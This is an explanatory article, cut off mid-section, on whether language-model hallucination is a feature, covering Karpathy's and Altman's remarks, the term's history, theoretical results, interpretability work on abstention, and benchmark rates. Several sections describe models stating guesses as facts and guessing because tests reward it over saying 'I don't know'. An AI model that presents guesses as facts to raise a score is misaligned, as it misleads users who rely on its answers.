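# Hallucination as creativity: Karpathy's "dream machines" and the claim that hallucination is a feature

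## What Karpathy and Altman said

In artificial intelligence, hallucination usually means false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a quotation from a book that does not contain it. Most users treat it as a defect, but in 2023 two prominent figures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described it more favorably. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher, wrote that hallucination is all that language models do, and called it their greatest feature. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that much of the value of these systems is related to it. People still repeat both remarks, often without the surrounding sentences, which change their meaning considerably.

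### How a language model writes

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word). It writes everything, even a whole essay, by calculating a probability for every possible next piece based on the text so far, picking one, adding it and repeating the process.

Suppose the text so far is "The painter grew up in". If the painter is famous, the right town appeared many times in the training text and gets nearly all the probability. For an obscure painter, the probability is spread over several plausible towns, and the program picks one anyway. The sentence reads smoothly in both cases, and the reader can't tell from the wording whether the town is well supported or a guess.

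A bare language model only runs the loop. OpenAI turns one into an assistant, ChatGPT, by adding further training, standing instructions, web search and other tools. Engineers can train an assistant to answer "I don't know", or have it look up the painter before it replies.

### Two senses of one word

Computer scientists have used "hallucination" in two ways since the 1980s. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024) traces one of them to work on text. In 1982 John Tait described a flaw in FRUMP, an early program for analysing text. The program would find the story it expected in a document, whatever the document said. Tait called this the "hallucination of matches". He was bothered most that the program gave no sign of difficulty, and he thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis at all.

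The other usage comes from work on images. In a 1985 thesis on fingerprints, Eric Mjolsness wanted a network that would turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, and called that stage of the process "hallucination". In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word the same way for a program that sharpened blurry pictures of faces. Every pixel the program added was "hallucinated", including the accurate ones.

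So there is a narrow sense, in which hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, and a wide sense, in which it is any text that a model generates from learned patterns, true or false. The narrow sense is the ordinary one today, and the one to assume wherever nothing marks the other. Pearson prefers the wide sense but thought that it had not crossed over from images to chatbots. Karpathy's post is a fairly clear case in which it had. (Karpathy had form here: a 2015 blog post of his already described models that "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs.)

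### Karpathy's post of December 2023

Karpathy published the post on X on 9 December 2023 under the heading *On the "hallucination problem"*, which Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reproduced. He had earlier led AI work at Tesla. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he was working on a kind of personal assistant in the manner of JARVIS, the fictional butler program from the *Iron Man* films. He was therefore defending a property of the thing he was paid to build, though he was also one of the people who had to deal with its consequences. (He has since changed sides, in a manner of speaking: Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported his move to OpenAI's rival, where he works on the first and largest stage of training.)

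A forum repost titled *Fake news* has the full text. Karpathy begins by saying he has some trouble with questions about the "hallucination problem" in large language models (LLMs), because "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do. They are dream machines." A user's prompt starts the dream, he writes, and the model continues it from a "hazy recollection" of its training documents. Most of the time the result is useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is factually wrong. Karpathy says this looks like a bug, but the model is doing what it always does.

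He then compares the model with an idealised search engine that takes a query and returns the most similar document in its database, word for word. It never invents anything, but it also never responds with anything new, so one could say that it has a "creativity problem". Karpathy describes the language model as "100% dreaming" and the search engine as "0% dreaming".

Karpathy then adds a qualification that people tend to leave out. He grants that when people complain about hallucination they mean the assistant, "a product like ChatGPT", which is a far more complex system than the model inside it. He lists ways to reduce the problem in assistants. The most common is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model to continue from, so that it relies less on its memory. The system can also draw several answers to the same question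 and look for disagreement, since guesses tend to vary more than answers the model knows. It can have the model review its draft or check its claims one at a time, and it can use tools. Researchers can also try to read the model's uncertainty from the numbers inside the network.

Karpathy ends the post by saying that he is being "super pedantic", but that the bare model has no hallucination problem, because hallucination "is not a bug, it is LLM's greatest feature." He then says that the assistant "has a hallucination problem, and we should fix it."

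Taken literally, the post contradicts itself, because it says that the language model "has the hallucination problem" when comparing it with a search engine, then concludes that it has none. The charitable reading, which is probably right, is that a property is only a problem relative to some purpose. If a bare model is given the opening of a life story, inventing the rest is a perfectly good way to continue the text, which is its purpose. The same invention is a failure in an assistant, whose purpose is to answer questions. Karpathy also changes the sense of "hallucination" between the last two sentences, first praising it in the wide sense of generating any text, then calling for a fix to it in the narrow sense of generating false statements. Anyone who quotes the "greatest feature" line alone, and takes the word in its ordinary sense, wrongly credits him with praising false statements.

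The search-engine comparison shows that a machine that can only copy will never produce anything new, but it doesn't follow that a machine that generates must produce falsehoods to be inventive. The percentages suggest a trade-off between accuracy and invention. Karpathy gives no argument for this trade-off, and in his own list of remedies he assumes that engineers can cut the falsehoods without turning the assistant back into a search engine.

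Karpathy later seems to have gone back to using "hallucination" in its ordinary sense. In a talk on the future of software, which Metacast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) dates to 19 June 2025, he discussed what he called the psychology of language models. Circleback's *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, a set of notes rather than a transcript, lists hallucination among the models' "cognitive deficits", alongside poor self-knowledge. That is very different from calling it their "greatest feature", but it doesn't retract the earlier claim, since a person can admire how the models generate text and still deplore their errors.

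### "Hallucinations = creativity"

The idea was circulating at Microsoft ten months before Karpathy's post. On 7 February 2023 the company opened a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, to a wider audience. The chatbot soon began behaving very strangely, and Microsoft restricted it to five messages per conversation. *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) quoted a defence of the chatbot from a Twitter account with no picture or profile. Willison attributed the account to Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, and later added a note that this was confirmed.

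"Hallucinations = creativity", Parakhin wrote. Bing tries to produce the most probable continuation of a text from all the data it has. Very often the continuation is correct, and sometimes no person has ever written it before. Engineers can suppress hallucinations, but then the chatbot is "super-boring" because it answers "I don't know" all the time or only reads out the search results, which can also be wrong.

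Parakhin's equation of hallucination with creativity is a stronger claim than anything in Karpathy's post. But Parakhin also conceded that Bing lacked the right tone of voice, because "it shouldn't sound so confident in those situations." A guess that the chatbot labels as a guess is no longer a hallucination in the narrow sense, yet it may be just as original. If tone is the problem, then equating the two is wrong, or at least too hasty.

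Microsoft's next step fits the concession better than the slogan. On 2 March, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, Bing's users gained a choice between "creative, balanced and precise" responses, and Parakhin said that the new version should not have the hallucinations people had met before. By then, "hallucinations" may have covered Bing's emotional outbursts as well as its factual errors. If creativity and hallucination were the same thing, it would make little sense to offer a creative setting while promising fewer hallucinations.

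### Altman, from Delhi to the podcast

*Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...* (O'Brien, 2023) describes an exchange in which Altman discussed hallucination on a visit to Delhi in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who had spent years getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, pointed out that a hallucinated recipe is a serious matter. His example was apt because he wanted the systems to produce something new, but one wrong ingredient could still make the dish inedible.

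Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then people would no longer be talking about it. He said there was "a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy" and that the model would have to learn which of them a user wanted. He also told the audience, to laughter, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth.

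The better-known remark came in September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, asked Altman about the hallucination problem. In the edited transcript, Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that much of the systems' value is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate", and that this is not obvious. He says that people who want to look something up already have databases, and that these systems are powerful because they can come up with new ideas. One could do "the naive thing", he says, and tell a model "never say anything that you're not 100% sure about", and the model would comply, "but it won't have the magic that people like so much."

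Altman also said that users sometimes want the systems to be creative and sometimes want them to be factual. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) includes his next sentence, "That's what we're working on", which the edited transcript omits. With that sentence, his answer reads less like a defence of errors and more like a description of an engineering task.

Altman's argument about "magic" rests on an extreme case. A model that speaks only when it is certain would be dull, since few interesting ideas are certain. But there are options between that model and one that states its guesses as facts, as Parakhin had already pointed out. Altman came close to this point later in the interview, when he described intelligence as involving the ability to hallucinate and come up with novel ideas, together with "a feedback loop to test those". Testing is an important part of that description, and a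 chatbot that gives its first guess has skipped it.

Altman does not seem to have called hallucination a feature. The word appears neither in Salesforce's transcript nor in the longer quotation in TechCentral.ie, whose headline uses "magic" instead. The label seems to come from people who wrote about the event. The web address of a summary on the news aggregator Sumability, *OpenAI CEO Defends AI 'Hallucinations' as Novel Perspectives, Not Lies*, preserves a headline that called hallucinations "more feature than bug". A reader commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus attributed the idea to Altman, writing that errors are a feature, "as Sam himself said". In the same interview, Altman spoke of flaws rather than features, saying that creative work can "tolerate the flaws in our current systems quite well".

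Benioff was harsher in his conference keynote, which ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023* covered. "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies", he said. He spoke some hours before Altman's "magic" remark, according to ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023*, though some accounts present the two men as arguing. Benioff was also selling a "trust layer" for Salesforce's own AI products. "Lies" is not very accurate, because a liar knows the truth and means to hide it, and a program that fills in a plausible town need not do either. In June Benioff had been more matter-of-fact. "We're not going to solve this problem", he told Murray (2023) of *Fortune*, and a person should therefore always check the text before sending it.

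Altman's two years ended in June 2025. That month, on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, he said he found it interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much, because "AI hallucinates. It should be the tech that you don't trust that much" (Barchart, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Shocked ‘People Have a High Degree of Trust’*, 2025). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Warns Users Against Blind Trust in AI* (Chawla, 2025) reported that he had relied on ChatGPT for advice about nappy rash and his baby's naps, and had to remind himself that it is not always right. The models may well have improved as much as he promised in Delhi, but he had also predicted that nobody would still be talking about hallucinations, and he was still talking about them himself. CleanTechnica's *AI Keeps Claiming To Know Stuff It Doesn’t* (2026) described an interviewer confronting him with another false claim from ChatGPT in the spring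 of 2026.

### Three claims

These remarks contain three different claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The same-process claim is that a model generates true and false statements by the same process. Karpathy put it most plainly, and Parakhin's account of Bing implies it. Some of the industry's sharpest critics hold it too. Four months before Karpathy's post, the linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that language models "are designed to make things up. That's all they do", and concluded that the problem "isn't fixable". Karpathy said nearly the same thing about the models but concluded that OpenAI and its competitors should fix their assistants. The claim alone evidently does not settle whether hallucination is good or whether it can be fixed.

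The creativity claim is that a model's ability to produce new ideas depends on its tendency to hallucinate. Parakhin said this outright. Altman made a weaker claim, saying "heavily related" rather than "depends on", and Sundar Pichai of Google has said something similar. Karpathy made the claim only in the wide sense, in which hallucination covers everything a model generates. In that sense it is nearly true by definition, because a model has to generate something to produce a new idea. The narrow version, in which hallucination means getting facts wrong, needs evidence. Bown objected to it early on in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, arguing that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong.

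The feature claim is that people should see hallucination as a valuable property of the model, not a defect. Karpathy made this claim about the bare model, but in the next sentence he denied it about the assistant. Altman leaned towards it at Dreamforce without using the word, and Benioff rejected it. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, came closest to making it about a product. Jasper's software helps marketing firms write their pitches, and Orlick told O'Brien that "hallucinations are actually an added bonus" because customers got ideas from them that they would never have had themselves. An odd sentence or two does little harm in a pitch, but Orlick said in the same interview that companies like Google, whose search engine has to get its facts right, "have to fix this problem".

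## Is hallucination all that a language model does?

In the wide sense of the word, hallucination is all a language model does. The loop that generates all of its text uses probabilities based on patterns in the training text, and no step in it compares the result with the world. The same procedure therefore produces both true and false sentences. Karpathy's claim that "hallucination is all LLMs do" also assumes that "hallucination" should name this procedure rather than the mistakes it produces.

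### One procedure, two answers

Suppose a model has to complete "Albert Einstein was born in the month of" and "Adam Kalai was born in the month of". Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who studies hallucination, and far fewer documents mention his birthday than Einstein's. To use made-up figures, the model might give "March" a probability of 97% for Einstein, but only 12% for Kalai, with 8% for each of the other months. If the program always picks the most likely word, it writes "March" both times. Einstein was born in March but Kalai was born in the autumn, so the same calculation produces a true sentence about Einstein and a false one about Kalai.

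Real models behave much like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

A model can also answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another, because most assistants choose their words partly at random. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt. The leading model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

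The premise that nothing checks the text against the world is true of a language model on its own. Web search gives an assistant an extra step, but the model still writes the final answer by the same loop and can misstate what the search found.

The same-process claim explains why a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, but not why the model gets facts about Einstein right and facts about Kalai wrong. Kalai and colleagues are unconvinced by accounts that blame word-by-word prediction, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They trace the errors to the goal of the first stage of training, matching the statistics of a body of text. Their analysis would also apply to a program that wrote whole paragraphs at once.

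### A word that covers everything

The obvious objection to Karpathy's usage is that if every output is a hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes the false ones. If an AI assistant in a hospital gives the wrong dose of a drug, telling a nurse that it "hallucinated" in this wide sense doesn't tell her the dose is wrong, because the same would be true of the right dose. People would then need a new word for false outputs, although "hallucination" already had that meaning. People also don't usually name a procedure after its failures. A weather service runs the same simulation whether its forecast turns out right or wrong, but people call only the wrong forecasts busts.

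Karpathy's defenders can reply that the wide sense of "hallucination" corrects a common mistake. Many users assume that a chatbot normally looks facts up and that a hallucination is a rare error in the lookup. If that were true, a fluent and specific answer would be a sign that the chatbot had found the record. Karpathy was right to reject this assumption when he contrasted language models with search engines.

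That is a good reason to make the remark once, to someone who holds the mistaken belief, but a weaker reason to change the vocabulary, because "the model generates its answers and does not look them up" makes the same correction without the ambiguity. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, keeps the narrow sense, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

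### What differs inside the model

A well-supported answer and a guess can differ inside the model even if the same process produces both, though people sometimes take the same-process claim to rule this out. The birthday example already shows one difference, 97% versus 12%, and researchers have found others further inside the model.

The best-known work is Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), follows the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to the account quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model has a default circuit that makes it decline questions. When the model has information about the subject, a group of internal features suppresses that circuit and the model answers. Hallucinations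 can occur when this mechanism misfires because the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. This would explain why an assistant may decline to discuss an obscure person but invent details about a famous one.

Claude's makers trained it, as an assistant, to decline to answer when it is unsure. A model without such training may have an internal signal of uncertainty and not use it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model of Classical Chinese whose internal measures of uncertainty could in theory support an "I don't know". The model never expressed this uncertainty unprompted, even though its training text contained expressions of doubt, which it had learned as turns of phrase.

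Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared an internal signal with behaviour in ten open models from five families. They used questions with no definite answer, as well as reading-comprehension and multi-step questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. Just before the model wrote its first word, they took its score for the most likely word that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

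Given a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the number ranked the answerable one higher about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Yet the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in the earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and later ones reduced it, often by too little. A small add-on program trained to read these components was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were by default.

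So the procedure is the same but the internal state differs, and engineers can use the difference. The evidence is limited because the ten models are far smaller than the leading assistants, and the signal indicates whether a question has an answer, which is easier to detect than whether a particular answer is true. Using such signals also has drawbacks. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a system that answered only when the model's internal signal marked a name as familiar abstained more often on obscure names, so people and places with little written about them would get worse service. In the same experiments, an operator who could alter the model's internal activity could suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

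### Why unseen statements tend to be false

A signal that the model doesn't know a fact can stop it from guessing, but can't supply the fact. The main mathematical results on what happens if the model guesses anyway build on a 2024 paper by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Kalai and Vempala imagine a huge but finite set of possible statements, a few of them facts. The training text is a random sample of the facts and contains no errors, an assumption that favors the model. The sample leaves out some facts, and the "missing mass" is the probability that the next fact drawn would be one of them. A model is calibrated if, when it gives a group of statements equal probability, the group's total probability matches how often those statements really occur. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at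 least roughly the missing mass.

One can estimate the missing mass by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

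This leaves open whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving it up would not be enough. They replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. Even a wrong birthday counts as an innovation in this sense. Every hallucination is an innovation, because they assume the training data contains no errors. Their theorem gives the converse, that a model that innovates at all will very probably hallucinate.

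The proof takes two assumptions. The first is that facts are rare: there are at most K of them, far fewer than the U statements that the training text does not contain. The second is that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It follows that any particular unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/U, which is tiny. If the model gives some probability to even one such statement, that statement is almost certainly false. For the amount of hallucination to expect, the result is

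expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/U).

For example, suppose a model never saw the birthdays of ten people. With 365 possible dates each, there are 3,650 possible statements about their birthdays, of which ten are true and 3,640 are false. If these statements make up 5% of the model's output and are all equally likely, the false ones make up about 4.99% of its output. A true one appears about once in every 7,300 statements the model makes.

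Concentrating the guesses doesn't help. Das and Srivastava write that a model must "either scatter or spike and both strategies fail." If the model puts the whole 5% on one date for one person, there is one chance in 365 that it makes no error and 364 in 365 that the full 5% is wrong, so the average error is again 4.99%. For any way of dividing the 5%, the same reasoning gives at least a 90% chance that 4.86% or more of the output is false.

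The theorem also rules out the possibility that enough training text would by itself cure the problem. Kalai and Vempala's earlier work left this open because, without an extra assumption, its guarantee weakens as the training text grows. In the newer result, the size of the training text doesn't matter by itself. More data can help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but nearly everything the model still makes up about the rest will be false.

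Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on very simple programs that predict each word from the few before it. In one test they trained the programs on invented biographical records, and every record that a program made up was false. In the other they used 2,350 customer reviews, and the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the judgments in that test, which came from one set of human labels and four language models, covered only whether a text could pass as a review. That depends more on whether the text makes sense than on whether it is true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

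### Where the theorem stops

There is good reason to doubt that the second assumption, that unseen truths and unseen falsehoods look alike, holds generally. It is about right for birthdays, since a person's name gives no reason to prefer 14 March to 15 March. But it fails badly for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can tell that 417 + 386 is 803 and not 804, even if it has never seen that sum. It could keep producing new sums, with a high innovation rate and no hallucinations.

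The failure is complete, even under Das and Srivastava's relaxed version of the theorem. That version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and its guarantee weakens as r grows. The sum of two three-digit numbers can be anything from 200 to 1,998, so each sum has 1,799 candidate answers, one of which is right. For a model that has fully learned the rule, the right answer is certain, which makes r equal to 1,799 and reduces the guarantee to zero.

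OpenAI makes the same distinction using spelling and pets' birthdays. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. But no model could work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many labelled photographs it had trained on. Errors of the first kind can persist too, but a better model removes them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

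The theorem is therefore about arbitrary facts, and much of what people want from a model isn't arbitrary. Das and Srivastava suggest that innovation leads to hallucination when the model has no feedback on which of its new statements are true. They write that if people or programs can test the output and adjust the model accordingly, it may be possible to reduce hallucination while the innovation continues.

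### "I don't know"

A model need not guess, even about arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues head one passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have been through only the first stage of training. Their counterexample to inevitability is a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

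"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," also by Kalai and Vempala, is consistent with this paper. A program that abstains makes no new claim about anybody's birthday, so it can avoid hallucinating without contradicting the theorems. It has to give up calibration, because the training text contains far more confident statements of birthdays than admissions of ignorance. That would be a serious fault in a model meant only to imitate text, but users of an assistant have little reason to mind. Emily Bender's claim that the problem "isn't fixable" is therefore too strong for assistants, though the database example also shows that an assistant that never hallucinates might be of little use.

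Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

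Kalai and colleagues propose to remedy this by stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. A test might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer gains one. At exactly 90% confidence, a guess gains nothing on average, and below that it loses points, so abstaining is the better choice. The model still needs a reliable estimate of its own confidence, which the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied had only in part.

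### Hallucination rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, not among all questions. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

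When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found the lowest rate, 28%, in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. The rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported the lowest rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison is rough because this revised version, launched in October 2026, left out questions that had become too easy, but the change in questions alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

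The improvement isn't general. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor. Together, these figures imply about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than its predecessor but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out in its overall score. On the revised test it still led on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon beat it 54 to 46 on the score that subtracts errors.

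The two years Altman had given OpenAI to bring hallucination under control ended in June 2025. Five months later, when OpenAI's flagship model didn't get a question on this benchmark right, it still gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer more than four-fifths of the time. By the autumn of 2026, at least one company, Google, had come close to what Altman forecast.

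## Do new ideas depend on hallucination?

Researchers usually call something creative if it is both new and fitting for the task, so neither a random string of letters nor a word-for-word copy of a good poem qualifies. This definition is a problem for the claim that new ideas depend on hallucination, because a false statement doesn't fit when the task is to report facts, however new it is.

### Three inventions

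Suppose a user asks for a ghost story, and the model sets it in Saltmere, a fishing town that doesn't exist. The town is new and suits the story, but it isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense, because the model doesn't present it as a real place. If the user had asked where to spend the weekend and the model had suggested Saltmere, the suggestion would have been a hallucination and useless to the user.

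Bown describes a case in which GPT-4 was asked to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that began "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" GPT-4 had made up everything after the colon, although those words happen to be the title of another paper on a related subject. The result would be a decent title for a new paper, but it is wrong as a citation. The same words would be just as inventive if GPT-4 had offered them as a suggestion, so the error adds nothing to their originality.

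Whether an idea is good is a separate question from whether the model hallucinated. Suppose a chemist asks why a catalyst keeps failing, and the model suggests traces of copper in the solvent. Suggesting copper as a possibility to test isn't a hallucination, even if the test rules it out. But the model has hallucinated if it cites a study that never took place, even if copper turns out to be the cause.

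So a new idea need not be a hallucination. But these examples are single outputs, and the creativity claim is about a model's tendencies. A model that readily invents towns may also readily invent citations, and training that discourages one may discourage the other. Parakhin predicted this effect for Bing, but only experiments can show whether he was right.

### Generating and evaluating

Bown's main argument comes from research on human creativity. A creative problem has no known solution, so a person has to search for one. Bown compares the search to a radar beam, which sweeps the sky systematically when the locations of objects are unknown. The person also needs some way to recognise a good result, so creativity involves both generating ideas and evaluating them. In brainstorming, participants do these at separate times, producing as many ideas as they can and judging them later.

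On this account, a hallucination is an idea that hasn't been evaluated. Bown rated GPT-4 highly as a generator and thought it could criticise ideas too, but left the final judgment to the user, because the model doesn't share the user's goals. One of Bown's examples is a supermarket app that invented recipes from the contents of a customer's basket. It recommended a new "aromatic water mix" that would have given off chlorine gas.

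Bown allows that creativity might benefit from a temporary suspension of disbelief. This is probably the soundest part of the creativity claim, since somebody who rejects every thought that might be false won't have many ideas. But as Bown says, we can let our minds wander "without mistaking our imagination for fact". So creativity in general doesn't require factual error, though this doesn't show that a language model can separate imagination from fact as people do.

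### Turning up the temperature

The best evidence that models can't easily separate new ideas from hallucinations comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes these to about 73%, 23% and 4%. A higher temperature therefore gives unlikely words a better chance, whether they are inspired or wrong.

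In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) tested the effect on four of Meta's open Llama models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had the models answer 856 factual questions 50 times each, and every question had at least three accepted answers. Their hallucination score was the share of wrong answers, and their creativity score was the number of distinct correct ones. Both scores rose when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. The larger models also tended to score higher on both. The paper concludes that creativity "always comes with hallucination".

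Suppose a model is asked 50 times to name a moon of Jupiter. At a low temperature it might output "Europa" every time, for a creativity score of 1 and no errors. At a higher temperature it might output "Europa" 35 times, "Io" eight times, "Ganymede" twice and "Titan", which orbits Saturn, five times. That would raise the creativity score to 3 and the hallucination rate to 10%. "Io" and "Titan" both result from the wider spread of guesses, but "Titan" did not help produce "Io". A program that checked the answers against a list of Jupiter's moons would remove "Titan" and leave the creativity score at 3.

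None of these answers is a new idea, either. The creativity score counts only answers already accepted as correct for the question, so it measures variety among known facts. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is narrow and leaves out originality in open-ended tasks. Their results also suggest that the amount of error that comes with a given amount of variety isn't fixed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers also drew answers from the earlier ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they judged that the eighth layer balanced the two scores better than the last layer did.

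*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms behind creative generation "necessarily increase hallucination risk". It too points to temperature, where a low setting gives accurate but repetitive text and a high one gives more variety but more errors. This is a fair description of temperature, but it doesn't show that creative generation necessarily increases the risk. Temperature is a crude control that, when raised, makes every unlikely word more likely whether or not it is any good, so the trade-off may not apply to better methods.

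### Reducing hallucination

A more direct test is to apply methods that reduce hallucination and see whether creativity falls. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, did this with three methods, expecting all of them to do harm:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
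- DoLa compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier layer, and favours words that gained support in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation is the document-fetching method on Karpathy's list of remedies.

The researchers tested the methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One set of tasks had 199 programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques. A program's novelty score was the share of its techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The other set had 50 story prompts with up to 39 requirements each, and the novelty score measured how rarely the stories repeated short sequences of words. Only three of the models wrote stories, and none used retrieval to do so.

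Chain of Verification raised the novelty scores in most cases, by as much as 12.5%. DoLa usually lowered them, by up to 8%. Retrieval made no consistent difference. Both extremes came from the smallest model, and most of the other changes were only a few per cent. Separate scores for meeting the requirements, which for the programs included working correctly, barely changed.

If creativity depended on hallucination, reducing hallucination should not increase creativity. But Banerjee and colleagues report no measure of hallucination before or after using their methods. They chose the methods because other researchers had developed them to make models more factual, but we don't know how much the methods reduced hallucination in these programs and stories. It's also unclear what would count as a hallucination in a ghost story. The novelty score for programs counts unusual techniques even in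 code that doesn't work, so it covers only the "new" half of creativity. The experiment therefore shows that these methods need not make a model dull, but it can't show how creativity changes as hallucination falls.

The researchers also looked into why DoLa lowered the scores. They found that activity in the early layers, which DoLa works against, best predicted unusual solutions. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to novelty and weakened those least linked to it, novelty rose and the solutions met the requirements as well as before. The drop in scores may therefore come from DoLa's particular design and not from greater accuracy itself, though again they didn't check whether the altered models made more false statements.

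### Seventy-nine models, eighty tasks

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, measured imagination and hallucination in the same answers. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, each of which invited invention within limits, such as finding unusual uses for an object, solving a practical problem with a short list of tools, or writing a story that respects a sheet of facts. They scored every answer for imagination, defined as producing "novel and appropriate content", and for hallucination, meaning content that the task didn't support.

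In one story, the characters have to find their way out of a building with flickering lights and a broken compass. The fact sheet mentions raised cracks in the marble floor and a woman, Priya, who remembers left and right by touch. One model had Priya read the cracks as a map to the exit, which got a top score for imagination and included no unsupported detail. In another story, set in a foggy market, a character has to return a lost pouch of coins. The model had him work out which stall the coins came from by their weight. Nothing on the fact sheet supports this, so it counted as hallucination.

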